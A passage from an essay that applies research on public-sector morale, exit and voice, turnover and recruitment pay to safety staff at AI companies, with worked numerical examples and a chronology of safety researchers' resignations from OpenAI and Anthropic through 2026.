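Spenkuch and colleagues found a similar pattern when they split contracts by how unpredictable their costs were. The effect was 1.3 points for the less predictable half and 0.8 for the rest. But unpredictable contracts usually overrun far more, so the effect was a smaller share of their usual overrun, about 4% compared with 10% for predictable contracts. The evidence that disagreement does the most harm in complex work is therefore weaker than the headline result, and comes mainly from the split by size.

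Low morale is a likely explanation for the fall in performance. Officers whose politics differed from the president's didn't get more contracts or harder ones, and their promotions didn't depend on performance any more or less than before. A large government survey offers some support for the morale explanation. In the supplement to their paper, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) used it to compare groups of staff with more and fewer Democrats as presidents changed. The effect of a Democratic president on morale was 0.10 standard deviations higher in a group made up entirely of Democrats than in a group with none. The corresponding differences were 0.11 for identification with the agency's mission and 0.07 for willingness to put in extra effort.

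These changes are small: a rise of 0.10 standard deviations would move a typical employee from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The survey was anonymous and didn't ask about party, so Spenkuch and colleagues estimated respondents' party from their sex, minority status and department. Usually, fewer than half of the people invited replied.

Managers may also account for part of the change in morale. Employees aligned with the president reported more trust in their supervisors and more useful feedback from them, though these differences were even smaller. If a mission shift damages relations between staff and their managers, a better manager might restore some of the lost effort without a return to the old mission.

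### From procurement to safety testing

Safety testers resemble procurement officers in that both use a lot of discretion and neither is paid much extra for doing the job well. Some testers who lose faith in their employer's mission will therefore probably become less careful. The change would be harder to see than in procurement, because a contract eventually produces a final bill, whereas nobody may ever learn about a flaw that a tester missed.

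The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over to AI companies. People who join the civil service expect to serve presidents they didn't vote for, and they know that another election is coming. A researcher who joined an AI company because of a particular promise expected the company to keep it, and has no set date when it might be restored. Party membership is also a crude measure of disagreement, since many Republicans don't mind buying computers for a Democratic administration. These differences suggest a larger effect at AI companies.

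Researchers can leave more easily than most civil servants, and companies can move unhappy staff to other work. If the most disappointed people go, those who remain may work about as hard as before. Spenkuch and colleagues consider it an open question whether disagreement over the mission matters more in government or in private firms.

Even a small drop in effort, hard to notice in any one tester, could matter because a mission shift affects many testers at once. Suppose five people test a model independently, and each has a 50% chance of finding a certain dangerous flaw. All five will miss it about 3.1% of the time. If each tester's chance falls by 6%, to 47%, all five will miss it about 4.2% of the time, which is about a third more often.

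There is also reason to doubt that testers' effort would fall at all. A tester who thinks the company has become reckless can still serve their own mission by finding flaws, which may be the best remaining way to restrain the company. By contrast, an officer's good work helps carry out the president's programme, and a Democrat's letters for Romney help Romney.

Whether such a tester works harder probably depends on what leaders do with the results. Finding a flaw is worth roughly the harm it would cause multiplied by the chance that leaders will act on the report. Suppose the company drops other precautions, so that an undetected flaw would do twice as much harm as before. If the chance that leaders act falls from 80% to 60%, the tester has 1.5 times as much reason to keep looking as before. If it falls to 20%, the tester has half as much. By this logic, OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1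 Astra gave its testers a good reason to keep searching, whatever they thought of the company's wider direction. Koppel and Regner's result counts somewhat against this argument, since the workers they studied made no extra effort for their own cause unless they knew the employer shared it.

None of these studies measured effort inside an AI company, so any claims about effort there are inferred from other kinds of work. Output is a poor measure of effort, because better pay or better AI tools could raise output while careful checking declined. A company could measure effort better by secretly planting known flaws in some of its models and recording how many its testers found each year. It would need to keep the difficulty of the flaws and the testers' tools as constant as possible, and to follow the same testers over time, as Spenkuch and colleagues did with procurement officers. Otherwise,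 the average could change just because some testers had left.

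## Who leaves, and what their leaving does

Staff who lose faith in a company can also leave it. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman explained how exit (leaving) can undermine voice (complaining). Nigeria's state railway gave poor service for years even though lorries competed with it for freight. Hirschman thought the competition had made things worse, because the customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries instead of complaining. The railway could manage without their money because the state covered its losses, but it had lost the customers most likely to make it improve.

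A company that loses its most safety-minded researchers is in a similar position if it can easily replace their labour. People who can't leave may object harder. The Intercept (2017), discussing whether federal officials should resign under President Trump, quoted Hirschman's remark that people with "nowhere to exit to" use their voice "with special energy and dedication". He was describing members of American political parties who fought from within until they won the presidential nomination.

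In Hirschman's account, loyal members put up with decline for longer before leaving, which gives their objections time to work. But leaders can ignore objections from people who will never leave, so objections probably carry the most weight when they come from staff who could leave but don't want to.

Recruits who join for a mission may be loyal to the mission and not to the company. Nobody can tell the difference while the company pursues that mission. Once the company's goals shift, the loyalty that kept them there gives them a reason to resign.

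### Who should go first

Suppose two researchers each earn $500,000 a year at a safety-minded AI company. One values its mission at $200,000 a year and the other at $20,000. The company's goals then shift, and each researcher now values its mission half as much. A rival that still has the old mission offers each of them $450,000 a year.

The committed researcher's job was worth $700,000 to them, counting pay and mission, and is now worth $600,000. The rival's offer is worth $650,000 to them, so they leave. The other researcher's job has fallen from $520,000 to $510,000, and the rival's offer is worth $470,000 to them, so they stay.

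Without the rival, the less committed researcher would leave first. An ordinary software company could hire that researcher for anything above $510,000, but it would have to pay the committed one more than $600,000, because the current employer still offers half the mission and the software company offers none of it. So the most motivated people leave first after a mission shift only if they can find the old mission somewhere else.

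For a researcher who comes to think the company's work is dangerous, the mission becomes a reason to leave, and they may do so without another job lined up.

### Shares and silence

Companies can delay these departures with unvested equity, shares that employees receive only if they stay until a set date. If the committed researcher would lose $100,000 of shares by leaving this year, staying is worth $700,000, more than the rival's offer. The shares keep the researcher at the company but don't restore any motivation. They also discourage voice, because an employee dismissed for being difficult may lose the same shares. This gives employees more reason to keep quiet than the people Hirschman described, who had nowhere else to go.

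Vested shares, which employees keep when they leave, have a more mixed effect. Someone who can sell a few million dollars' worth doesn't need a salary, so Anthropic's stock market listing may make it easier for long-serving staff to resign. But a former employee who still holds shares loses money if public criticism lowers their value.

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit paperwork included a promise not to criticise the company and a warning that departing staff who refused to sign could lose even their vested shares, which they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, expecting to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He remained under a separate confidentiality agreement. When the terms became public, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that the threat should not have been in its documents. The company then released former employees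 from the promise not to criticise it.

Because of those terms, the silence of people who left OpenAI before mid-2024 is poor evidence that they were content. Some may have had complaints but kept quiet for financial reasons.

Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* that Google DeepMind holds some researchers to agreements that stop them joining a rival for six to 12 months, during which it pays their salaries but gives them no work. These agreements make it harder for researchers to pursue the old mission at a rival that offers it.

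### Departures when the president changes

Governments provide better evidence on exit than companies do, because they keep records of everyone, including those who leave quietly.

Spenkuch and colleagues, whose work on procurement officers appeared in the previous section, also checked whether the party make-up of the US government workforce changes with the president. They could identify the party of almost two million employees between 1997 and 2019. Among political appointees, whom each administration chooses, the share of Democrats was 49 percentage points higher under Democratic presidents. Among career civil servants it was slightly lower, by an estimated 0.2 points. If many career officials quit whenever the other party won, and supporters of the winning party replaced them, the share of Democrats among career staff should rise under Democratic presidents and fall under Republican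 ones.

*Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2016) looked at departures directly, using the records of about 3.5 million employees outside the Department of Defense from 1988 to 2011. It found that 9.3% of senior career executives left in a new president's first year, compared with 7.7% in an ordinary year, or roughly 110 extra people out of 7,000. The paper estimates that local unemployment would have to fall by about five percentage points to produce a similar rise.

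Departures also depended on whether an agency's outlook clashed with the president's. Bolton and colleagues used experts' ratings to classify agencies as liberal, moderate or conservative. They counted liberal agencies under Republican presidents and conservative agencies under Democratic presidents as mismatched. In the third year of a presidency, senior executives in mismatched agencies were 1.7 points more likely to leave than those in other agencies. The gap then closed, and in second terms it reversed. Perhaps the president's appointees had come to trust the career staff, or perhaps the people most at odds with the administration had already left.

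Bolton and colleagues estimate that almost 26% of senior executives leave over three years when there is a new president, a mismatched agency and little presidential interest in the agency's work. The figure is just under 20% when there is no new president, no mismatch and plenty of presidential interest.

Most lower-ranking officials stayed. Those in the grades just below the senior executives were 0.4 points less likely to leave in a president's first year, possibly because departures above them had opened up promotions. Bolton and colleagues expected this difference between ranks because senior officials have influence to lose. A new administration that distrusts senior officials stops asking for their advice, whereas a junior official may never have met a political appointee.

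Both studies could be right about senior staff, although they seem to disagree. Suppose half the senior executives belong to each party. Over one year, 9.7% of those in the party opposing the president leave, compared with 8% of those in the president's party. Before anyone is replaced, the opposing party's share falls only from 50% to about 49.5%. Spenkuch and colleagues had too few senior executives in their data to detect a change that small.

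Bolton and colleagues measure the outlook of each agency but not of each employee, so they can't show that the people who left were the ones who disagreed. An executive with no strong views might leave an environmental agency because a hostile president had made the job miserable.

Employees of an AI company are probably more likely than civil servants to leave when goals change, because they may be able to do the same work for a competitor. A safety researcher can leave OpenAI for Anthropic, but there is no rival to the Environmental Protection Agency where its lawyers could go on working under the old policy. The civil service evidence suggests that the first to leave will be senior people who used to have the leaders' attention and whose objections carried the most weight.

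### Quitting when the policy goes ahead anyway

Cameron and de Figueiredo (2020), in *Quitting in Protest*, explain why an official might resign over a bad policy even if the employer will carry on with it. The official may find it much worse to help carry out the policy than to watch someone else do it, a motive they call clean hands.

In their model, a president imposes a policy, and each official who cares about policy decides whether to stay. Staying means taking part and suffering the loss. Leaving avoids the loss but gives up any chance of shaping policy later. The official therefore leaves if:

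loss from taking part now > expected value of still being there later

Among officials who disagree with the president, moderates are more likely to resign than extremists, because extremists have more to gain under a friendly successor. Suppose the president moves policy 0.4 units to the left. Every official on the right suffers the same loss of 0.4. If the future is worth 0.6 to an extremist and 0.2 to a moderate, only the extremist expects to gain enough to make up for the loss, so the extremist waits and the moderate resigns.

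Some moderates also face a president from their own side whose policies are too extreme for them. Most of them resign too, though a few stay, hoping to soften the next policy. As presidents alternate, the agency ends up with extremists and people who don't care about policy.

Waiting for a friendlier leader makes sense only if one is likely to arrive. AI companies don't hold elections, and the one attempt to remove Altman as OpenAI's chief executive failed within a week. By this logic, a disappointed researcher has less reason to wait than a disappointed civil servant. More researchers may stay because they hope to make a difference than because they expect a new leader, since a safety researcher can always believe that the next model will be a little safer if they stay.

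In Cameron and de Figueiredo's account, someone who quits in protest must both dislike the policy and expect little from staying. They don't discuss what outsiders can learn from a resignation, but this condition helps with that too. A colleague who dislikes the policy just as much may stay because they have more hope. Resignations therefore partly reflect how much influence people think they still have, and having few of them doesn't necessarily mean that a company's employees are content.

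Outsiders can learn more from a resignation if the person gave up something valuable and was in a position to see what they are complaining about. They can learn little about the company's goals from it if the person had a better job waiting.

### The AI departures in order

**The founders of Anthropic, 2020 to 2021.** Former employees' accounts of this split, given earlier, describe both worries about safety and personal conflict. The founders may have been reacting to a mission shift, since they left soon after OpenAI set up its for-profit arm, but they may also have wanted to run their own company. Leaving together let them keep their colleagues and their mission, which made leaving less of a sacrifice. It also created a rival that later leavers could join.

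Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led Superalignment, the company's team working on how to control very capable AI. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power. Both men resigned in the same week in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

Explaining why he left, Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). He also said that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. He was claiming that OpenAI had changed the priority of its goals, and OpenAI's records could confirm or refute his complaint about computing power. Sutskever made no such complaint. His farewell message expressed confidence that OpenAI would build AGI safely, although he soon founded a competitor, Safe Superintelligence.

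Others left around the same time. Kokotajlo said he had "lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI". Cullen O'Keefe, who worked on AI governance, became research director at the Institute for Law & AI.

Salib (2024), a law professor, argued in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* that all of these departures were evidence that OpenAI had clearly abandoned its commitment to safety. In his view, OpenAI's models and enormous resources made it the best place in the world for anyone worried about AI risk, and such people would not otherwise have left. He also considered whether safety work had become obsolete, but replied that Sutskever and Leike could then have moved to equally prestigious jobs making OpenAI's models more capable.

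The argument fits Leike fairly well, since he said much the same. It is weaker for the others. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, which shows that OpenAI was not the only good place to do the work, so leaving meant giving up less than Salib supposed. O'Keefe's new job might have attracted him whatever OpenAI was doing. Kokotajlo was more careful about his former colleagues' reasons. He told Fortune that he couldn't speak for everyone, but suspected that many shared his belief that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready for it.

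Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on preparing for AGI, also left in October 2024, writing that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for it. He cited limits on what he could publish as one of his reasons. Fortune (2025) reported in January that another researcher, Steven Adler, had left and had described the race to AGI as a risky gamble. Both men criticised the whole industry, so their departures are weaker evidence of a change at OpenAI in particular.

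*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly resigned and warned of risks within a single week in February 2026. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause about a week after that report. Staff might have known the change was coming, so a connection is possible, but the order of events doesn't establish one.

**Jacob Coxon, September 2026.** Coxon helped to train new models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. His resignation post accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed how much was at stake, whereas Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt they had to win the race because nobody else would be as responsible.

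PBS summarised Coxon's complaint: both companies care more about beating their competitors than about safety. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), however, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, though he feared it would have to cut corners later. As The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out, he did not call the safety work fake. He thought it was inadequate to the pressure around it.

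His departure is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic's mission had shifted. He arrived after the company had revised its scaling policy, and he objected to an idea it has held from the beginning, that careful people should stay at the front of the field. It is better evidence that he meant what he said. Coxon told Axios that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and he has left the industry altogether, so neither better pay nor a rival's mission explains the move. (He still has shares in OpenAI, which could gain from Anthropic's embarrassment, but he criticised OpenAI too.)

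Two senior colleagues who stayed then backed him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". His exit seems to have encouraged others to use their voice. Hirschman noticed the same thing in 1993, when he revisited his theory to explain why East Germans who had stayed began to protest in 1989 as others fled.

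David Robinson left OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years, where he led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic, he said the company rushed from one launch to the next and left too little room for care. He wanted AI companies to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant.

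Robinson criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that this "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

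News of the three safety researchers' dismissal broke two days before the essay appeared, but the press reports don't connect the two events. Robinson may well have left before the news came out, since an OpenAI spokesperson said on 3 October that he had left the previous week (Yicai, *OpenAI安全系统团队负责人辞职*, 2026).

Robinson objects that OpenAI, after years of working by trial and error, kept doing so as the errors became more dangerous. He isn't describing a change of goal either. Staff who joined expecting a company to become more careful as its models improved can lose faith in it if it keeps its old habits.

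### Ordinary turnover and better pay

Ordinary turnover can produce a news story every year about researchers quitting over safety. Suppose a company has 100 safety staff, and they leave at the company-wide rate of 15% a year. About 15 will leave each year even if nothing changes. Two of them will probably say publicly that they are worried about AI, because the company chose people who care about AI safety.

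To show that safety staff were leaving at an unusual rate, an observer would have to compare their departure rate with the rates for other staff and for earlier years. AI companies don't routinely publish these figures. In August 2024, Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on AGI safety had left. That is high for any employer, but the group was small and the estimate came from a critic.

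The best public data on retention come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm. Nolan reports its figures for people whom each company had hired over the two years to 2025:

| Company | Share of recent hires who had stayed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% |
| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta | 64% |

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way. For moves from DeepMind to Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to one.

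This is what the theory predicts if staff at OpenAI thought it had drifted from its mission and that Anthropic had not. But OpenAI kept about as many of its recruits as Meta, which people don't generally join for a safety mission, so OpenAI's turnover looks fairly normal for a big technology company. DeepMind's figure is probably due in part to the agreements that stop its researchers from joining rivals. The flow of engineers to Anthropic was even more lopsided from DeepMind than from OpenAI, though DeepMind had no comparable public dispute over its mission.

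Anthropic had other attractions as a fast-growing startup whose models were popular with programmers, and its employees told SignalFire that they had a lot of autonomy. The figures cover all recruits or all engineers, most of whom don't work on safety. They also come from an investor with its own interest in the startup market, and they predate the events of 2026.

Some prominent departures from safety jobs look like ordinary ambition. Lilian Weng, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left in 2024 to help found Thinking Machines Lab, according to WIRED. The startup, run by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, had hired 20 people from OpenAI before it was announced. Mia Glaese has since replaced Weng's successor, Johannes Heidecke, and OpenAI says the change will give safety work an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches.

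Better pay explains only some moves. OpenAI reportedly offered bonuses of more than $2 million, and extra shares worth $20 million or more, to stop researchers joining Sutskever's company. Anyone who refused wanted something else, possibly a larger stake in a younger company. The departures of Kokotajlo and Coxon are harder to explain by money, since each was prepared to give up shares and neither left for a richer employer. Money or mission could explain Leike's move, because Anthropic gave him both the mission he said he wanted and shares that later became very valuable.

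### When leaving helps somebody else's checks

A researcher who leaves still cares about safety, so a check that one company loses may reappear elsewhere. Rivals are the most obvious beneficiaries, but their gain doesn't equal the company's loss.

Suppose two companies each have five testers like those in the previous section, who each find a given flaw half the time and together miss about 3% of flaws. If two testers move from one company to the other, the share of flaws missed rises to 12.5% at their old company and falls below 1% at their new one. If the companies' models have equally many flaws, the two companies together miss more than twice as many as before. The move would make the public safer only if the old employer had been ignoring what its testers found, or if the new one's models were much more dangerous.

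People who leave can also build checks that no company owns. *Quitting in Protest, but to Where?*, a 2026 conference paper that uses LinkedIn data, found that federal officials who care about policy go disproportionately to nonprofits, where they continue to influence it. Paul Christiano similarly left OpenAI in 2021 and founded a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. His exit gave OpenAI the outside evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and gave its Foundation a safety-minded director. However, this took five years, and METR still depends on OpenAI for access.

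The public route is faster. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within days, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* credited the resignation with drawing public attention to AI risk. A month later the same newsletter reported that six AI companies had signed an accord with the White House. The break-ins over the summer and the employees' July letter had already put the companies under pressure, so it is hard to credit Coxon with the accord.

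The information a leaver can give the public or a regulator also goes out of date. Robinson can describe how OpenAI prepared 12 launches, which is more useful to a regulator than a general warning, but he won't see how it prepares the next one. Hubinger and Marks, who still work at Anthropic, will see what it does with its next model, but they could lose their jobs if they talk about it.

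## Who is hired afterwards

The people hired to replace those who resign have chosen the company as it is now. As they come to outnumber the employees who joined for the old mission, morale and effort recover, as the economic model predicts, but the company does not regain its old internal check.

In the 1980s the psychologist Benjamin Schneider described how organisations fill up with similar people through attraction, selection and attrition. People apply to organisations whose goals resemble their own, interviewers choose the applicants who seem to fit, and recruits who don't fit tend to leave. The founders' goals set the pattern, which can outlast the founders because each generation of staff picks the next. If Schneider is right, a company could lose its safety culture by hiring different people, even if its leaders left the written safety policy unchanged.

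When an organisation's goal changes, attraction probably adjusts slowly, because a reputation for caution may keep drawing cautious applicants for years. Selection can change as soon as interviewers start looking for something else. Changes in selection are also harder for outsiders to see than attrition, because a researcher who resigns can explain why in public, while a rejected cautious applicant rarely knows the reason.

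Attraction may also be weaker than Schneider thought. In an experiment in *Do People Make the Place*, people received job offers from two organisations and accepted the one they found more attractive. Those who chose one organisation differed from those who chose the other in their need for achievement, but not in any other need the experiment measured. A company's position on catastrophic risk might divide applicants more sharply, but it would be unwise to assume that applicants sort themselves and interviewers hardly matter.

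### How quickly a workforce can change

An invented example shows how much depends on recruitment. A firm has 500 staff, 60% of them safety-motivated, when its goals shift. Over the next year, 20% of the safety-motivated staff and 8% of the others quit, leaving 240 safety-motivated staff and 184 others. The firm then hires 576 people to reach a total of 1,000.

If 60% of the recruits are safety-motivated, the safety-motivated share of staff ends the year near 59%, almost unchanged. If only 20% are, it ends near 36%. The table also shows what would happen if the two groups quit at the same rate, and what would happen if the firm only replaced the people who left.

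| Quit rate, safety-motivated staff | Quit rate, others | Safety-motivated recruits | Final share if the firm doubles | Final share if it stays at 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 60% | 59% | 57% |
| 20% | 8% | 20% | 36% | 51% |
| 8% | 8% | 20% | 38% | 57% |

In the firm that doubles, hiring a different kind of recruit lowers the share by 23 percentage points, and the extra resignations lower it by three. In the firm that doesn't grow, each lowers it by about six points. So at a fast-growing company, a change in who is hired can matter far more than resignations, even though only the resignations make the news.

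Resignations and hiring aren't fully separate causes, though. The example treats everyone as equal, but the people who leave may be the ones who ran the interviews. If 60 senior researchers leave and their successors choose the next 576 recruits, some of the effect of hiring is due to the resignations.

The number of safety-motivated staff rises in every version where the firm doubles. Even in the worst case it goes from 300 to 355, so the firm could truthfully say it employs more such people than ever, but they would make up a smaller share of its staff. If the firm put people into teams of five at random, about 1% of teams would have had no safety-motivated member before the shift. A year later about 11% would have none, so nobody on those teams would have a personal reason to spend extra time on an odd test result.

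Dilution could also push the firm below the threshold in Besley and Ghatak's later model, and the mission would then fade even if nobody else resigned.

Meanwhile, morale would appear to improve. Suppose every safety-motivated employee dislikes the new direction and everyone else likes it. Approval in a staff survey would be 40% just after the shift. With 20% of recruits safety-motivated, it would reach 64% a year later, and 75% after a second year of the same growth, quit rates and recruitment. Leaders might conclude from the rise that they had persuaded staff, even though nobody had changed their mind.

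### Believers under neutral managers

A change in who manages the staff can matter as much as a change in the staff. *Value Oriented Organizations with Value Neutral Hierarchies* (Echeverría, 2012) explains how competition for money can put managers with no strong convictions in charge of staff who have them.

In the model, a donor such as a government or a large foundation pays for research whose quality it can't easily judge. Researchers who love the work will do it for less than others would, but they don't tell the donor, so the donor pays more than it needs to. The researchers spend the difference on projects of their own choosing. A manager may find proof of this, and can either report it or keep quiet.

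Suppose the difference is $2 million. If the manager keeps quiet, he or she can demand some of the money from the researchers, but the quarrel uses up half of whatever the manager takes. The manager can also leave the money with the researchers, and may get some satisfaction from seeing them use it. To get an honest report, the donor has to pay at least as much as silence is worth to the manager:

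| What the manager feels each dollar left with the researchers is worth | Price of an honest report | What the donor saves |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| 80 cents | $1.6 million | $0.4 million |
| $1.20 | $2.4 million | Nothing, so it doesn't ask |

A donor with only one organisation to choose from has to accept whichever manager that organisation appoints. The researchers will want the devoted manager in the bottom row, or no manager at all.

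If two organisations compete for the money, the donor will choose the one whose manager costs less to keep honest. An organisation with an 80-cent manager loses to one with a 70-cent manager, which loses to one with a 60-cent manager. This stops at 50 cents, because a manager who cares less than that would take the money, and keeping them honest would cost no less. The winning organisation has researchers who are committed and a manager who will report on them. The researchers accept this because they would otherwise get no funding, and because the manager doesn't always find the proof.

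The result holds only if somebody can tell a neutral manager from a devoted one. Otherwise each organisation would describe its manager as neutral but appoint a devoted one. Echeverría suggests that a board or human resources department could do this screening. In this example, if the manager finds proof in 30% of cases, screening is worth up to $300,000 to the donor, so it is more likely where a lot of money is at stake.

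An organisation with its own money can ignore all this. Echeverría's example is American universities, which once did what their donors dictated. As the universities grew rich, they became more interested in research and began to choose their top administrators from among their researchers.

Neutral managers protect the donor's goals from staff who would rather pursue their own, so a funder who cared a lot about safety might want them. They become a problem for safety when the funder cares less about it than the staff do. At an AI company the funders are mainly investors, and the equivalent of the $2 million might be computing power and researchers' time used for safety work that the investors wouldn't have chosen to fund. A neutral executive would tell the investors how much of that work the company could cut.

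Echeverría wrote about nonprofits but thinks the argument could extend to other organisations that a funder can't fine for failure. The argument fits Anthropic only in part. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, which makes it look like one of the rich universities. A special class of share also lets the founders largely run the company as long as enough of them stay, so investors can't easily replace them with neutral managers. But by the same reading, Anthropic has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, so it still has to care what funders and customers think.

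OpenAI has recently been hiring executives from large technology companies. Haranas (2026), in *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026*, reports that it recruited ServiceNow's head of marketing and the leader of Google Cloud's partner programmes as part of a push to sell to big businesses. These appointments show which skills OpenAI wanted, but they are poor evidence about its managers' values, since a head of marketing can worry about AI as much as a researcher does.

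### Pay, careers and the people they attract

AI companies pay so much that their wages no longer screen out people who don't care about the mission. High pay might also put off people who do care. Economists have tested whether it does in field experiments that randomly varied job advertisements, and their results conflict.

The strongest evidence for the worry comes from Uganda, where BRAC, a large development charity, was recruiting women to visit their neighbours' homes, give health advice and sell household goods. The women receive no wage but keep a margin on what they sell, so their earnings vary widely. Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, could therefore advertise different earnings for the same job without lying. The experiment covered 315 microfinance groups with 4,863 potential applicants. Some groups saw a leaflet advertising earnings of up to 200,000 shillings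 a month (about $59), some saw a figure of 30,000, and others saw a minimum of 7,000 (about $2).

The high pay figure attracted about three applicants per vacancy and the low one about two, according to *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty policies. But women who had volunteered in health before were 36% less likely to apply under the high figure than under the low one, according to Deserranno's *Essays in Development Economics* (2015), a thesis containing an earlier version of the study. When the recruits later had a chance to give money to a public health charity, those from the high-pay groups gave 55% less.

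The high-pay recruits also did the job less well, carrying out fewer checks on pregnant women and new mothers. Within two years they were about 14 percentage points more likely to quit. Some may have quit out of disappointment, because they expected to earn more but had the same earning opportunities as everyone else. The gap in quitting shrank by 40% when Deserranno allowed for differences in how socially motivated the recruits were, so the leaflet seems to have affected quitting partly through whom it attracted.

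The high pay figure apparently changed how women saw the job. About 40% of those who saw the low figure thought health promoters did the work mainly to earn money, and the high figure raised that share by seven percentage points. Deserranno argues that pay can have this effect only when applicants don't already know the job, and BRAC had never operated in these villages.

A Zambian experiment found almost the opposite. The government was creating a new job for rural health workers, and officials feared that advertising it as a career step would attract ambitious people with little attachment to their villages. In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent*, Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 48 districts to one of two recruitment posters. One advertised new skills and a route to becoming a nurse or clinical officer, while the other emphasised serving the community.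 All the recruits then trained together for a year and received the same information about promotion, so later differences in their work should reflect the kind of people each poster attracted rather than differences in their career incentives.

Panels interviewed 1,585 applicants. The career poster attracted people with better exam results. These applicants scored slightly lower on a measure of concern for others (2.34 against 2.51), though the gap could be due to chance. There was no gap among the applicants with the best exam results. The panels mostly chose from that group, and their hires in the career districts made 29% more household visits. The proportion of young children who were underweight fell by 25% relative to the other districts.

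Ashraf and colleagues explain this by the other jobs open to able people. Well-qualified people usually have better options than becoming a village health worker, so those who apply probably care about the work. Career prospects attract more of these people. They also attract less able people who care less, but a panel that hires on ability rejects most of those.

Higher pay did not attract less motivated applicants in Mexico either. The government wanted 350 agents to work in some of the country's poorest and most violent municipalities. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, randomly assigned a monthly wage of 3,750 or 5,000 pesos to each of 106 recruitment sites, which drew 2,254 applicants. Applicants at the high-wage sites had earned 22% more in their previous jobs than those at the low-wage sites. They also scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on an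 intelligence test and 0.09 higher on an index of motivation for public service, according to J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*. The higher wage raised the acceptance rate for job offers from 43% to 58%.

The motivation index came from a questionnaire that people filled in while applying for a job, so some may have overstated their motivation. Dal Bó and colleagues found little sign of this. The experiment also ended at recruitment, so it can't show whether the better applicants did better work.

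Dal Bó and colleagues also explain when higher pay should do harm. Higher pay attracts people who could earn more elsewhere. If ability and public spirit are unrelated in the population, the extra applicants will be less public-spirited on average than the people who would have applied anyway. If the most able people are also the most public-spirited, and the link is strong enough, higher pay attracts applicants with more of both qualities.

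### What carries over to AI companies

The Ugandan result probably carries over least well. Most engineers already know roughly what a job at OpenAI or Anthropic involves and that it pays extremely well, so they would learn little from an offer of another $100,000. But applicants can't directly observe whether a company still holds to its mission. If it began to advertise its bonuses instead of its safety research, they might reasonably conclude that it no longer holds to its mission, and those who cared most about it would be the most likely to go elsewhere.

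The Zambian result is reassuring only for employers that pay able people less than they could earn elsewhere. A talented engineer who applies to a charity probably cares about its work, but one who applies to Anthropic may be doing so only because it pays more than any other employer that would hire them. The Mexican result depends on whether more able people are also more motivated, and nobody has shown whether the best AI engineers are more or less worried about AI than the rest.

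All three experiments also measured a wish to help people, which is different from a willingness to confront an employer. A devoted village health worker might never question an instruction from the ministry.

Taken together, the experiments show that good pay seems to widen the choice of recruits where applicants know the job. They don't support a general rule that good pay drives out motivated people. At an AI company, high pay gives interviewers more candidates who are concerned about safety if they still look for that concern, but if they have stopped looking, the extra candidates make it easier to fill jobs with people who lack it.

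### How many people work on safety

Anthropic's workforce grew fivefold in the 21 months to September 2026, so what its staff as a whole believe depends largely on the recent recruits. As a hypothetical example, if 60% of the original staff and 20% of the recruits were motivated by safety, the overall share would now be 28%, even if nobody had left.

OpenAI is growing quickly too. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends* (2026), a page that tracks companies' job advertisements, counted 749 open posts on 21 August, almost as many as the company's entire staff in November 2023. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026), which covers only the British branch, reports an average of 110 staff there in 2025. Neither figure separates safety roles from other roles.

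The advertisement that had been open longest, at 3.2 years, was for a researcher in robustness and safety training. One for an alignment researcher had been open for two years. Two for data and software engineers had been open for 2.9 years, so the long openings are weak evidence that safety specialists no longer want to work at OpenAI. A company that always needs more of a certain kind of person may leave the advertisement up.

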